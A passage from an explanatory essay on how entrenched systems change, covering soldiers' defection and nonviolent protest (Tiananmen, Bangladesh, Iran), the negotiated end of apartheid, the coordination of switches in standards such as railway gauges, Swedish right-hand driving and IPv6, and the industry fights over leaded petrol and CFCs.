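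Deng Xiaoping, who chaired the party's military commission, then assembled perhaps 200,000 soldiers from many parts of the country. Most had no friends or relatives in Beijing. Officers kept them away from newspapers and taught them that they were facing a counter-revolutionary rebellion. With so many separate armies around the city, a commander who refused orders could not expect the others to follow him. On the night of 3 June the troops shot their way to the square, killing at least hundreds of people and possibly more than 2,000.

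Bringing in outsiders explains only some of this obedience, because Xu's own 38th Group Army did much of the shooting on the western approach to the square, under the officers who replaced him. Removing one general was enough to stop his refusal from spreading, much as changing one threshold stops a cascade. Some other units did hesitate. The 28th Group Army halted among angry crowds on 4 June, and many of its men abandoned their vehicles.

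China's leaders also depended less on other countries than East Germany's did. The Chinese Communist Party had come to power through its own army, while East Germany's leaders owed their position to the Soviet army. And Deng gave clear orders. China's leadership had split over the protests as well, but the main opponent of martial law, party leader Zhao Ziyang, had lost his influence before the shooting began. The party formally dismissed him later in June.

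The year before, a protest in Burma had failed despite support from nearly every part of society. In August 1988 hundreds of thousands of students, monks, workers and civil servants joined a general strike. The army fired on them with automatic weapons and killed more than 1,000 in three days. The opposition won about 80 percent of the seats in the 1990 election, but the ruling generals ignored the result.

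### How often nonviolent campaigns succeed

Stephan and Chenoweth collected data on 323 resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Each aimed at a major political change, usually the end of a regime, a foreign occupation or rule by another country, so the list leaves out movements like the American civil rights campaign. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. If it fell short of that but won significant concessions, such as limited autonomy, they called it a limited success. They counted all others as failures, including campaigns still going on in 2006.

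By this measure, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. Security forces defected on a large scale in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about 32 percent of the successful violent ones.

The study's best-known result is that defection made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed. That number multiplies the ratio of successes to failures, not the chance of success. For example, if two campaigns succeed for every three that fail without defection, the success rate is 40 percent, ignoring limited successes. Multiplying the ratio of successes to failures by 46 gives about 31 successes for each failure, or a success rate of 97 percent. This more than doubles the chance of success, which is still a very large effect, but the exact number is uncertain because the estimate is based on only 94 campaigns. Defection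 had no statistically significant effect on the success of violent campaigns.

Stephan and Chenoweth had expected nonviolent methods to produce more defections, since soldiers have less to fear from protesters who do not attack them. They found no significant effect. They suggest that their measure was too strict, because it left out civil servants and counted only major breakdowns in obedience. Leipzig supports that explanation, since party officials there mattered more than soldiers. Still, the study gives better evidence that defection accompanies success than that nonviolence causes defection.

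Critics have raised three main problems with Stephan and Chenoweth's comparison, and the two acknowledge much of the difficulty themselves. One is that their list probably misses nonviolent movements that the police crushed before anyone outside noticed. They asked experts to suggest missing failures, but cannot know how many remain. If a list has 100 nonviolent campaigns with 53 successes, it would take 104 more failures to bring the success rate down to 26 percent, the rate for violent campaigns. That is possible, since most suppressed protests are small. But the list of violent campaigns also leaves out small revolts, because its main source includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

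Campaigns are also hard to sort into violent and nonviolent because many used both methods. In the Philippines, for example, a communist guerrilla army had been fighting Marcos for seventeen years before the Manila crowds gathered. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley later found that riots were associated with political liberalization in nondemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004, which suggests that some campaigns listed as nonviolent may have succeeded partly because of rioting.

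Reverse causation is a harder problem. Soldiers may defect because they can see that the government is about to fall, as Croatian and Serbian auxiliaries did in 1944. People may also choose peaceful protest where the government already looks weak, and take up arms only where protest is hopeless. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign at its peak and noted only whether defections had occurred, so they could not test whether the defections or the government's weakness came first. They call their causal claims tentative. In Manila the order is fairly clear, because the first officers defected when Marcos still had nearly all of his forces, although units that defected on the last day were joining a side that had almost won.

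### Why protest has worked less often since 2010

Chenoweth reported in 2020 that about 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 percent did after 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at about 8 percent. Some of the recent decline may be temporary if she again counted unfinished campaigns as failures, but the drop seems too large for that to explain all of it.

Chenoweth attributes part of the recent decline in the success rate of nonviolent campaigns to changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7 percent of the country's population at its peak, compared with 1.3 percent since 2010. Social media let organizers gather a crowd quickly, without first building the unions, churches or local committees that could keep a strike going for months. Demonstrations also put less pressure on a government than strikes do, because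 a ruler can wait for a crowd to go home.

cmarmitage's newsletter essay *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change* reports that Chenoweth thinks governments now screen and train their forces against defection, and that some use units with no ties to the area. China's leaders used such units in 1989. The trend is therefore partly a response to the earlier successes, and later rulers may be less surprised by this method than Marcos and Honecker were.

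### Leaders who fell and regimes that did not

Uprisings have still removed several leaders since 2024. In Bangladesh, students began protesting in July 2024 against a rule that reserved government jobs for descendants of veterans. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, responded with force, and the United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died, most of them shot by security forces. On 4 August army commanders decided their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and the army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, told her so. Huge crowds marched on the capital the next day, and she fled to India.

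Hasina's fall also ended her party's control of the state. An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus organized an election in February 2026, which the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won. Voters could again choose their government, though the interim government had excluded Hasina's party from the election.

Protesters in Madagascar gained less. In October 2025 an army unit called CAPSAT refused to shoot at young people demonstrating over water and power cuts, and escorted them into the centre of the capital. President Andry Rajoelina fled. Within a week one of the unit's officers, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, had become president and promised elections within two years. CAPSAT had also helped put Rajoelina in power in 2009, so its soldiers had twice decided who would govern, and both times the population had to wait for a vote. The Wuchang mutiny of 1911 likewise helped a general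 become president of China.

Iran's protesters failed to win over the soldiers. Demonstrations over the currency's collapse began in Tehran's bazaar in late December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 and 9 January 2026 the security forces cut off the internet and fired on crowds in many cities. The government admitted to 3,117 deaths, and human rights groups counted thousands more. No large unit changed sides. The Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the regular army, choose recruits partly for loyalty. They also own a large part of the economy, so their commanders could expect to lose their careers and fortunes, and perhaps their lives, under a new government.

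On 28 February, American and Israeli air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had held the post since 1989. Within about ten days, a council of clerics replaced him with his son Mojtaba. Despite Khamenei's death, the men who had fired on the crowds in January still obeyed the government.

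## The end of apartheid

South Africa's white government kept the loyalty of nearly all its soldiers and police, as Iran's government did in 2026, yet it gave up power through negotiation. The National Party had built apartheid, a system of racial separation and white rule, after winning the election of 1948. Africans made up about three quarters of the population but could not vote for the national parliament. Their main political movement, the African National Congress (ANC), had a guerrilla army that never came close to defeating the government's. Africans' greatest leverage was their labour, because the mines, farms and factories could not run without them.

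### Why employers came to need settled workers

Cheap African labour made South Africa's deep gold mines profitable. *The Economy and Poverty in the Twentieth Century in South Africa* (Nattrass and Seekings, 2010) cites an estimate that doubling African miners' wages in the early 20th century would have cut the mines' dividends and taxes by almost two thirds. In 1936, Africans made up 79.5 percent of the working population in all industries but received 19.6 percent of the national income, according to *Bending Colour Bar*. By about 1980, Africans held nearly nine in ten mining jobs and more than half of manufacturing jobs. Coloured people (the official term for people of mixed descent) and Indians together held about a quarter of manufacturing jobs.

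Employers' dependence on African workers did not at first give those workers much power. The state crushed the 1946 strike by African gold miners within days. Most black gold miners came from outside South Africa on temporary contracts, as *Labour Studies and Labour History in South Africa* notes, and the mines could recruit replacements across the region.

Employers came to need workers who were harder to replace. Manufacturing grew from 11 percent of the economy in 1948 to 21 percent in 1989, and there were too few skilled whites to staff it, so employers bought machines and trained Africans to operate them. From the late 1970s, mine owners also began to keep a smaller, more skilled workforce for the long term. Employers who dismissed such workers lost the time they had spent training them.

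*Privileged Race, Precarious Class* explains that many white workers voted for the National Party in 1948 because they feared competition from cheaper African labour, while white farmers feared losing their workers to the towns. The party promised both groups tighter control over where Africans could live and work. It assigned every African to one of ten ethnic "homelands", which covered about 13 percent of the country, and planned to make Africans foreigners in the rest of the country. Africans needed a pass to live in a city and could lose it if they lost their jobs.

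The government forced millions of people to move, but the urban African population still grew from about 2.2 million in 1951 to 5.6 million in 1980. Mhlongo's *Black Workers Strikes in South Africa* describes how industrialists trained black workers for jobs the law reserved for whites. Ministers tacitly agreed but said nothing in public, for fear of angering white voters.

### From the Durban strikes to the debt standstill

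In January 1973, workers at a brick factory in Durban stopped work, and within three months at least 60,000 people in the area had gone on strike. African workers had almost no legal right to strike, and employers usually dismissed strike leaders, so the Durban strikers refused to choose any. 18th-century sailors had similarly signed their pledges in a circle to hide who signed first. Many of the Durban strikers won small raises, and activists began to build unions.

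Three years later, police shot schoolchildren who were protesting in Soweto, a black township outside Johannesburg. The protests spread to more than a hundred urban areas and lasted over a year. In 1979 a government commission recommended legal recognition for African unions. Anglo American, the country's largest company, supported this because it preferred bargaining to constant confrontation. The government hoped that recognition would make the unions easier to control, but the unions used it to recruit members and grew quickly.

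A new constitution in 1983 gave coloured and Indian voters their own chambers of parliament but excluded Africans from parliament. A revolt began in the townships south of Johannesburg in September 1984. Residents stopped paying rent, boycotted schools and attacked black councillors and policemen, and by 1985 the army was occupying some townships. Late that year, unions with nearly half a million members formed the Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU), which demanded political rights as well as higher wages.

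By then foreign lenders were leaving. Loans had grown from 40 percent of South Africa's foreign liabilities in 1970 to more than 70 percent in 1984, according to the Overseas Development Institute, a British research institute. Banks can leave a country at risk of revolution faster than companies that own factories there, because they can decline to renew short-term loans. The American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans after the government declared a partial state of emergency in July 1985, and other banks followed. In August, many people expected President P. W. Botha to announce major reforms, but he gave a defiant speech instead. The currency, the rand, fell sharply, and the government suspended repayment of about $14 billion of foreign debt.

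### Elisabeth Wood's argument

The political scientist Elisabeth Wood's *Forging Democracy from Below* argues that this long unrest changed what business leaders wanted. Wood calls South Africa an "oligarchic society", meaning one in which the owners of the economy would earn less if the state did not coerce workers. Such owners usually support authoritarian rule. But if unrest makes that rule expensive enough for long enough, they may expect to do better under democracy and press the government to negotiate.

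Suppose a mining company earns 100 a year under apartheid when its workers don't strike, and would earn 70 under a democracy that let them bargain freely, so it defends apartheid. If strikes and expensive loans reduce its earnings to 60, it will prefer democracy, unless it expects an elected government to seize the mines, in which case it could earn nothing. The ANC's 1955 programme called for public ownership of the mines, so business leaders needed reassurance as well as pressure to accept democracy.

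Wood's main evidence is the long decline in private investment, which had been strong until the early 1970s. In *Un camino insurgente a la democracia* (2001) she shows that investment and capital flows responded to the Durban strikes, the Soweto protests and the revolt of the mid-1980s. The main interruption to the decline was a rise in the gold price around 1980. She cites a statistical study by James Heintz that attributes most of the fall in investment between 1971 and 1992 to political instability, measured by strikes and political arrests. The study controls for profit rates, the cost of capital and how much of their capacity firms were using.

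Executives she interviewed in 1997 gave similar accounts. One said that a strike in 1987 had cost the gold mining companies $150 million. An official of the Chamber of Mines recalled that in the worst areas barricades often kept a fifth of the workforce from getting to work.

Business leaders also acted on their changed interests. In January 1985 all the main business organizations, including the conservative Afrikaner ones, called for a common citizenship and an end to the pass laws. That September, executives of some of the largest companies flew to Zambia to meet the ANC's exiled leaders. These moves came more than four years before the government agreed to negotiate openly.

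Wood rejects the rival explanation that falling profits caused the decline in investment, because the timing does not fit. Nattrass and Seekings show that the profit rate in manufacturing fell steadily from 1960 to the early 1980s. But manufacturing investment grew by 12 percent a year in the 1960s, when profit rates were already falling, and total investment stayed weak after profit rates stabilized in the mid-1980s.

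Economic decline may still have helped cause the unrest. Growth slowed from 5 percent a year in the 1960s to 1.5 percent in the 1980s, and Nattrass and Seekings point out that the revolt of 1984 began largely in places where a slump in manufacturing had caused hardship. Some of the damage that Heintz attributes to unrest may therefore have started with the slump.

Wood's second case is El Salvador, where guerrillas imposed the costs. Its coffee production fell by 16 percent between about 1980 and 1991 but rose in Guatemala, Costa Rica and Honduras, so the war is a more likely cause than world prices. Rich families moved their money into commerce and services, which depended less on coerced labour, and their party made peace in 1992. Geddes's warning applies here because Wood chose two countries with the same outcome. Comparing them cannot show how often long unrest fails to bring democracy.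 The South African investment figures are better evidence because they cover both quiet and turbulent years.

### Sanctions, the Cold War and Angola

In October 1986, the United States Congress overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto and restricted trade with and investment in South Africa. Three months earlier, the CIA's *South Africa* (1986) had judged that two decades of preparation had insulated the economy fairly well from sanctions, though at a high cost to its potential growth. *Economic Sanctions*, a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, similarly cites South Africa as a country that found new suppliers and markets at a higher price. For instance, South Africa kept importing oil despite a boycott.

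The cost of sanctions looks larger if it includes the banks' withdrawal in 1985, though no government had ordered the banks to leave and they had commercial reasons to pull out of a country in revolt. Wood treats sanctions largely as a result of the unrest, citing a study that found they became more numerous and severe as more black workers went on strike. Sanctions added to the pressure on business, but they probably would not have been imposed on this scale without the unrest.

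People who had campaigned for sanctions gave them more credit. WHYY's *Mandela's South Africa makes case for potency of economic sanctions* reports that when Time magazine asked ANC leader Nelson Mandela in 1993 whether sanctions had hastened apartheid's end, he answered, "Oh, there is no doubt." Davis (1993), in *Squeezing Apartheid*, agrees that sanctions were important but concedes, after 27 years of campaigning, that they were neither swift nor overwhelmingly effective.

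The end of the Cold War helps explain why the government legalized the ANC in February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall opened. The ANC was allied with the South African Communist Party and had received Soviet weapons. With communism collapsing in Europe, whites had less reason to fear that an ANC government would abolish private property. But officials had been meeting Mandela in prison since 1985, so the end of the Cold War cannot explain why the talks began.

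South Africa had also been fighting in Angola, where its troops and their Angolan allies failed to take the town of Cuito Cuanavale in 1987–88. Cuba then sent thousands more soldiers. In December 1988 South Africa agreed to give up Namibia, which it had ruled since the First World War, in return for a Cuban withdrawal from Angola. The war was expensive, and white politicians learned from the settlement that they could make a deal with their enemies. But the ANC also had to leave its bases in Angola under the agreement, which made its guerrillas less of a threat to the government that later negotiated with them.

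Individual leaders affected when negotiations began. Botha allowed the secret talks but would not legalize the ANC, and he gave up the party leadership only after a stroke in January 1989. F. W. de Klerk, who was known as a conservative, beat the finance minister, Barend du Plessis, by 69 votes to 61 in the contest to succeed him. Du Plessis seemed more open to reform, so the party might well have begun negotiations under either man. The negotiations would probably have started later if Botha had stayed healthy.

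### Why loyal soldiers and police were not enough

Large-scale defection accompanied about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns that Stephan and Chenoweth studied, but it played little part in South Africa. White officers and conscripts belonged to the group that apartheid favoured. About half the police were black, but township residents attacked them as collaborators and burned many of their homes. This left black police dependent on the state for protection.

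These forces could still suppress an uprising. In June 1986 the government declared a national state of emergency and detained tens of thousands of people, and the township revolt subsided. But detaining workers did not get factories running again or give foreign banks a reason to return. As one mining executive told Wood, the government could outlaw an organization but not the workers. It also could not expel black workers, as Georgia had expelled the Cherokee, without ruining the economy that supported white people. In 1986 the government repealed the pass laws, after decades of trying to keep Africans from settling in the cities.

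Because the security forces were loyal to the government, most of them accepted its decision to negotiate. The ANC made this easier by agreeing that white officials, soldiers and police could keep their jobs for several years, and later by accepting an amnesty for people who confessed to political crimes. But some members of the security forces secretly armed the ANC's black rivals. Political violence killed about 14,000 people between 1990 and 1994.

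### From Mandela's release to the election

De Klerk freed Mandela on 11 February 1990, after 27 years in prison. Many whites opposed the talks that followed, and in February 1992 the National Party lost a safe parliamentary seat to the Conservative Party, which wanted to keep apartheid. De Klerk then asked white voters in a referendum whether he should continue the talks. Business groups paid for much of the campaign for a yes vote, and on 17 March about 69 percent voted yes.

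When the talks broke down in June 1992, the ANC and COSATU organized mass protests and a general strike, and negotiations resumed by September. The National Party wanted a lasting veto for the white minority, but the ANC agreed only to share cabinet posts for up to five years. In return for political power, the ANC moderated its economic programme. By 1992 it had dropped nationalization from its policy proposals, and the interim constitution of 1993 protected property rights. In April 1994 the ANC won almost 63 percent of the vote in the first election open to all adults, and Mandela became president.

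### What the majority did not regain

The political reversal was complete, since the majority can now choose and remove its government. In 2024 the ANC lost its majority and had to form a coalition. But apartheid's economic effects have lasted much longer. A government audit in 2017 found that white people, then about 8 percent of the population, owned 72 percent of the farmland held by individuals, while Africans owned 4 percent. These figures exclude land owned by companies, trusts and the state. Researchers estimate that the richest tenth of South Africans owned about 86 percent of household wealth that year.

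The political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo consider this a common result of negotiated transitions. They use the term "elite-biased democracy" for a system with free elections whose rules protect people who were rich under the old regime (Daily Maverick). The property clause fits their description, but it has not stopped all redistribution. Cox (2025) notes in *South Africa in History's Shadow* that the state has slowly returned considerable land to people whom apartheid evicted, and has raised everyone's pensions to the level only whites used to receive. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a law that allows the state to take land without compensation in some circumstances.

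Black workers' bargaining power has proved less durable than their right to vote. The mines laid off more than 200,000 people between 1987 and 1993, according to Country Studies' *Employment and Labor*. In a 1991 survey, manufacturers cited labour problems most often as their reason for replacing workers with machines. According to Nattrass and Seekings, industry-wide union agreements on minimum wages also made it hard for small low-wage firms to survive. By the end of the century, fewer than half of working-age South Africans had a job, and those without one could not use strikes to exert pressure.

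## Changing technical standards and phasing out hazardous products

White South Africans stood to lose power, land and protected jobs when apartheid ended. A technical standard, by contrast, can last even when nobody gains from keeping it, because no user wants to be the first to leave. Its users mainly need someone to set a date for them all to switch. Leaded petrol, CFCs and asbestos lasted because their makers earned money every year that governments failed to act.

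### Why everyone waits for everyone else

Network effects and switching costs can together keep people using a standard that all of them would like to abandon. The first telephone, for example, was useless until somebody else had one, which is a network effect. European countries faced switching costs when they replaced Russian gas.

Suppose 100 firms exchange files in an old format, and each firm gains 1 coin for every other firm whose files it can read. A new format is better and would bring each firm that uses it another 30 coins, but converting costs 20. If everyone stays with the old format, each firm has 99 coins. If everyone converts, each has 99 + 30 − 20 = 109. One firm, deciding for itself, faces these results:

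| Other firms that convert | Its coins if it stays | Its coins if it converts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 10 |
| 44 | 55 | 54 |
| 45 | 54 | 55 |
| 99 | 0 | 109 |

A firm that converts alone loses 89 coins, so nobody starts. But a firm that expects at least 45 others to convert does better by joining them. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one with every firm on the old format and one with every firm on the new one.

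No firm gains by returning to the old format after the others have left it. A believable announcement that all 100 firms will convert on 1 March may therefore be enough to make them switch, without punishing anyone. The tenants' strike described earlier was harder to sustain because each striker could gain by going back to work.

Keeping an existing standard is sometimes the right choice. If converting cost 40 coins instead of 20, switching together would leave each firm with 89 coins, and the firms would be right to keep the standard they had.

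Luck can decide which standard people end up with. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red next time rises from one half to two thirds. Here the colours settle at an unpredictable mixture. If each draw raises a colour's chances more strongly than this, one colour eventually takes over almost the whole urn, but nobody can predict at the start which one.

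David's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which reached its present form in 1873, after the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to stop an early typewriter from jamming. Americans had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and newer designs soon removed the jamming problem. But the first touch typists learned on QWERTY, so employers bought QWERTY machines, and new typists then learned on what employers had. David calls it "the wrong system" and cites US Navy experiments of the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. They distrust the Navy's results, partly because Dvorak was serving there as an expert on such studies, and they cite ergonomic research that found his keyboard only about 2 to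 6 percent faster. They returned to the subject in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) because others were using the story to argue against free markets. Their case about the keyboards is stronger than David's, since such a small gain might never make retraining worthwhile for a typist. David's account of how a standard wins could still be correct, but it needs an example of a standard that its users plainly wanted to leave.

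### Moving the rails of the American South

Railway gauges provide a precedent for reversing technological lock-in, because the railroads paid to change them. In the early 1880s, most American trains ran on rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, but nearly 70 percent of the track in the South was 5 feet wide. Engineers had chosen these widths when railways were local and few people expected them to form a national network. Where the two gauges met, workers had to lift each car with a steam hoist and put a different set of wheels under it. The mismatched cars damaged the track and could tip over on curves. One company on the border, the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific, spent $33,355 on this work in 1885, about a fifth of its profit.

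*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) uses a simple model to explain why the railroads did not change one at a time. The model has two Southern lines laid end to end, one starting at the border and the other continuing inland. If only the border line converts, the break in gauge moves to where the two lines meet, and through traffic gains nothing. If only the inland line converts, goods have to cross two breaks instead of one. Both lines gain if they convert together. As long as conversion costs more than the border line would save on its own local traffic, the only stable outcomes are that both convert or neither does. The Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio did convert alone, in 1881 and 1885, which fits the model if the towns on their own lines provided enough traffic to cover the cost.

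The other Southern railroads could already make joint decisions through their cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which had fixed freight prices and divided traffic among its members since 1875. They agreed in July 1885 to change gauge and settled the details the following February. They chose 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the national standard for trains to run on both. On the evening of 30 May 1886 they stopped their trains. Over the next 36 hours, teams of workers moved one rail three inches inward along 13,000 miles of track. The share of Southern track that fitted the national network rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887. Gross estimates that the total cost was $1.2 million or more.

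Gross measured the effects using the cartel's records for 52 routes from northern ports to Southern cities. Steamships had always bypassed the breaks in gauge, so he could compare their traffic with that of the railroads. On the shorter routes, the railroads' share rose from 40 to 56 percent. The effect disappeared at around 700 to 750 miles, since changing a car's wheels cost the same on any journey and so mattered less on a long one. But total shipments grew no faster on the short routes than on the long ones, and the cartel did not lower its prices. The railroads took business from the steamships and apparently kept the savings. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, the South's largest railroad, had risen 17 percentage points more than would be expected from the movement of other railroad shares.

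Gross argues that the cartel helped by giving the railroads a place to agree on a date and by keeping prices high enough for them to recover the cost of the work, which competition might have prevented. He makes a stronger case that the cartel sped up the change than that the change required it. Railroads in several other regions had already given up their own gauges by the early 1880s, and Gross accepts that the South might eventually have followed without a cartel. The firms that coordinated the change took nearly all of the gain through 1890, when his records end, though he cannot rule out that customers benefited later.

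### Sweden moves to the right

Sweden's government had to set a date for switching from driving on the left to driving on the right, against the wishes of most voters. People in the neighbouring countries already drove on the right. Most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, as in those countries, so the driver sat next to the kerb and had a poor view when overtaking.

Official experts had recommended a change several times since the 1930s. In 1945 the upper house of parliament voted for it, but the lower house voted against it. A committee reported in 1954 that neither side of the road was better in itself, and that the main reason to change was growing cross-border traffic. It admitted that accidents would probably increase for the present generation and decrease for later ones.

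The safety argument was weak at the time. Insurers blamed about a third of the accidents involving cars from right-driving countries on the foreign drivers' inexperience with left-hand driving, but the committee could link only 49 of the 32,706 accidents that police investigated in 1953 to the difference in rules. In the advisory referendum of October 1955, 82.9 percent of voters wanted to stay on the left and 15.5 percent wanted to change (Kungl. Maj:t, 1963). Voters would pay for the change themselves, while much of the benefit would go to people who were then children or not yet born.

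Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* shows that waiting made Sweden's switch to driving on the right more expensive. Planners estimated the cost at 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. The 1963 bill put it at 400 million, and by 1967 the estimate was over 600 million. Inflation explains part of the increase, but Sweden also had many more cars, buses and road signs by then. Members of parliament could see that the cost would keep rising, and in May 1963 they voted for the change by almost six to one. A special tax on vehicles covered nearly all of the cost.

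A national commission then had four years to prepare. Road crews put up or replaced about 220,000 signs and covered many of the new ones until the day of the switch. They painted the new road markings in white beside the old yellow ones, and the authorities told drivers which colour to obey. Bus companies rebuilt or replaced thousands of buses whose doors would be on the wrong side after the switch. The commission decided not to let people practise driving on the right beforehand, because in simulator tests drivers who tried it and then went back to the left made more mistakes than those who had never switched.

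Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at five in the morning on Sunday, 3 September 1967. Traffic stopped for five hours in most of the country and for longer in the cities. Nearly 150,000 volunteers helped people cross the roads. Fatal accidents were well below the usual number for the season during the first two months, although cyclists had more injuries at first. Temporary speed limits and unusually careful driving probably explain much of the drop in fatal accidents, which did not last. In a poll about two months after the change, 57 percent approved of it and 20 percent did not. Baldwin suggests that some of those who approved may only have been accepting what they could no longer prevent.

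In 1955, nearly everyone in Sweden already drove on the left and most people preferred to stay there, so the vote was not a failure to coordinate. But the change had to happen all at once, because moving to the right a day early would have put a driver in the path of oncoming cars, and staying on the left on the Sunday of the change was just as dangerous. Once the government had fixed the date, even those who had voted against the change had good reason to obey.

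### The internet without a changeover day

No government can set a date for the whole internet to switch standards. Every device that connects to the internet directly needs a numerical address. The older system, IPv4, has room for 2³² addresses, or about 4.3 billion, fewer than the number of people alive. Engineers published a replacement, IPv6, in 1995. It allows 2¹²⁸ addresses, far more than anyone could use. But a machine that has only an IPv6 address cannot exchange data directly with one that uses only IPv4.

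On 1 January 1983, the managers of ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet developed, made its few hundred computers switch to IPv4. The Department of Defense paid for the network and could disconnect anyone who refused. By the time IPv6 was ready, thousands of independent companies, universities and governments ran the internet's networks, and nobody could disconnect them all.

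Engineers therefore designed the change so that networks wouldn't all have to move at the same time. Most networks that adopt IPv6 run it alongside IPv4. In the example of the 100 firms, this is like paying to use both formats. A firm that does so keeps its 99 contacts, so moving first is no longer a disaster. But it has little reason to hurry, because it can't stop paying for the old format until nearly everyone else has moved.

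Network operators also found ways to keep using IPv4 instead of moving to IPv6. Network address translation lets a household or even a whole neighbourhood share one IPv4 address. Companies that need more addresses have continued to buy them from other holders since the central stock ran out in 2011.

About 1 percent of Google's users reached it over IPv6 at the end of 2012, and nearly half did by late 2025. These figures count users rather than data volume and cover only Google's services. Around three quarters or more of users in France, Germany and India are on IPv6, but far fewer are in many other countries. Thirty years after engineers published the standard, networks still cannot turn off IPv4 without losing access to large parts of the internet. Gradual change has avoided the danger of a sudden switch, but the world has paid to run two systems for much longer than it would have with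 a deadline.

### Leaded petrol and the people who sold it

Hardly anyone made a living from the old standard in any of these changes, but leaded petrol had owners who profited from it. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment and wastes power. Ethanol also prevented knocking, but farmers could make it and no company could patent it. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell the lead additive.

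Doctors had known for centuries that lead is a poison. In 1922 a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that the lead additive in gasoline could become a serious threat to public health, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson later predicted that lead from exhausts would poison people too slowly for them to notice. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive died after suffering hallucinations and convulsions. New York and several other places banned leaded gasoline, and the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales the next year.

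The surgeon general appointed a committee, which had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use over many years might cause harm that its short study could not detect, and recommended that the government continue the research. The government did not, and Ethyl went back to selling the additive.

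Industry paid for the research on leaded gasoline. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont, which made the lead additive. For about forty years he was the leading American authority on lead and health. He found lead even in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. The villagers' lead probably came from their glazed pottery, so his supposedly natural level already reflected contamination. He also argued that the body could get rid of small amounts, and that the additive should stay on sale until somebody proved that it harmed the public.

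Manufacturers have a strong incentive to support this kind of caution about evidence. If an additive earns 100 million dollars a year, spending 5 million to promote doubt about its harms is profitable if it raises the chance of another year's sales by more than 5 percentage points. This can work even if the scientists who receive the money are honest, as long as they demand a standard of proof that takes decades to meet.

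Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study leaded petrol by accident. While measuring lead in meteorites and rocks to find the age of the Earth, he noticed that lead from the air was contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors had. Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. Patterson and his colleagues then measured lead levels in layers of Greenland ice and found that they had risen most steeply after 1940. The oil industry stopped funding his work.

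Patterson had shown that people were absorbing unnatural amounts of lead, but he had not measured how it affected them. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, collected milk teeth from schoolchildren near Boston. In 1979 he reported that those with the most lead in their teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least, though none had obvious lead poisoning. Poorer children tend to absorb more lead and also to do worse on such tests, so critics asked whether he had fully separated the effects of lead from those of poverty. Two psychologists who served as expert witnesses for lead companies later accused him of misconduct. A university hearing cleared him, and other researchers found similar effects in other groups of children.

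American regulators acted before Needleman's study appeared. A 1970 law required car makers to cut exhaust pollution sharply, and General Motors chose to do this with catalytic converters, which use a thin layer of metal to turn harmful gases into less harmful ones. Lead coats the metal and ruins it, so from 1974 larger American filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol for the new cars. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now had more to gain from unleaded fuel than from lead, so Ethyl lost a powerful ally.

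In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in ordinary petrol to protect public health. Ethyl sued, but in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled five to four that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm. This reversed the burden of proof that Kehoe had defended for decades. The strongest evidence then came from the reduction itself. Between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent, closely following the fall in leaded petrol sales.

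The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, but companies kept selling the lead additive abroad. In 2010 Innospec, the additive's last major maker, pleaded guilty over bribes to officials in Iraq and Indonesia, some of which were meant to delay the change to unleaded fuel. More than a hundred countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign with governments and oil companies to end its use. By then, most refineries could make unleaded fuel at little extra cost. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, though many small aeroplanes still burn leaded fuel.

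### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in the late 1920s. CFCs seemed much safer than the toxic or flammable gases they replaced, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, and then gives it up again:

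Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

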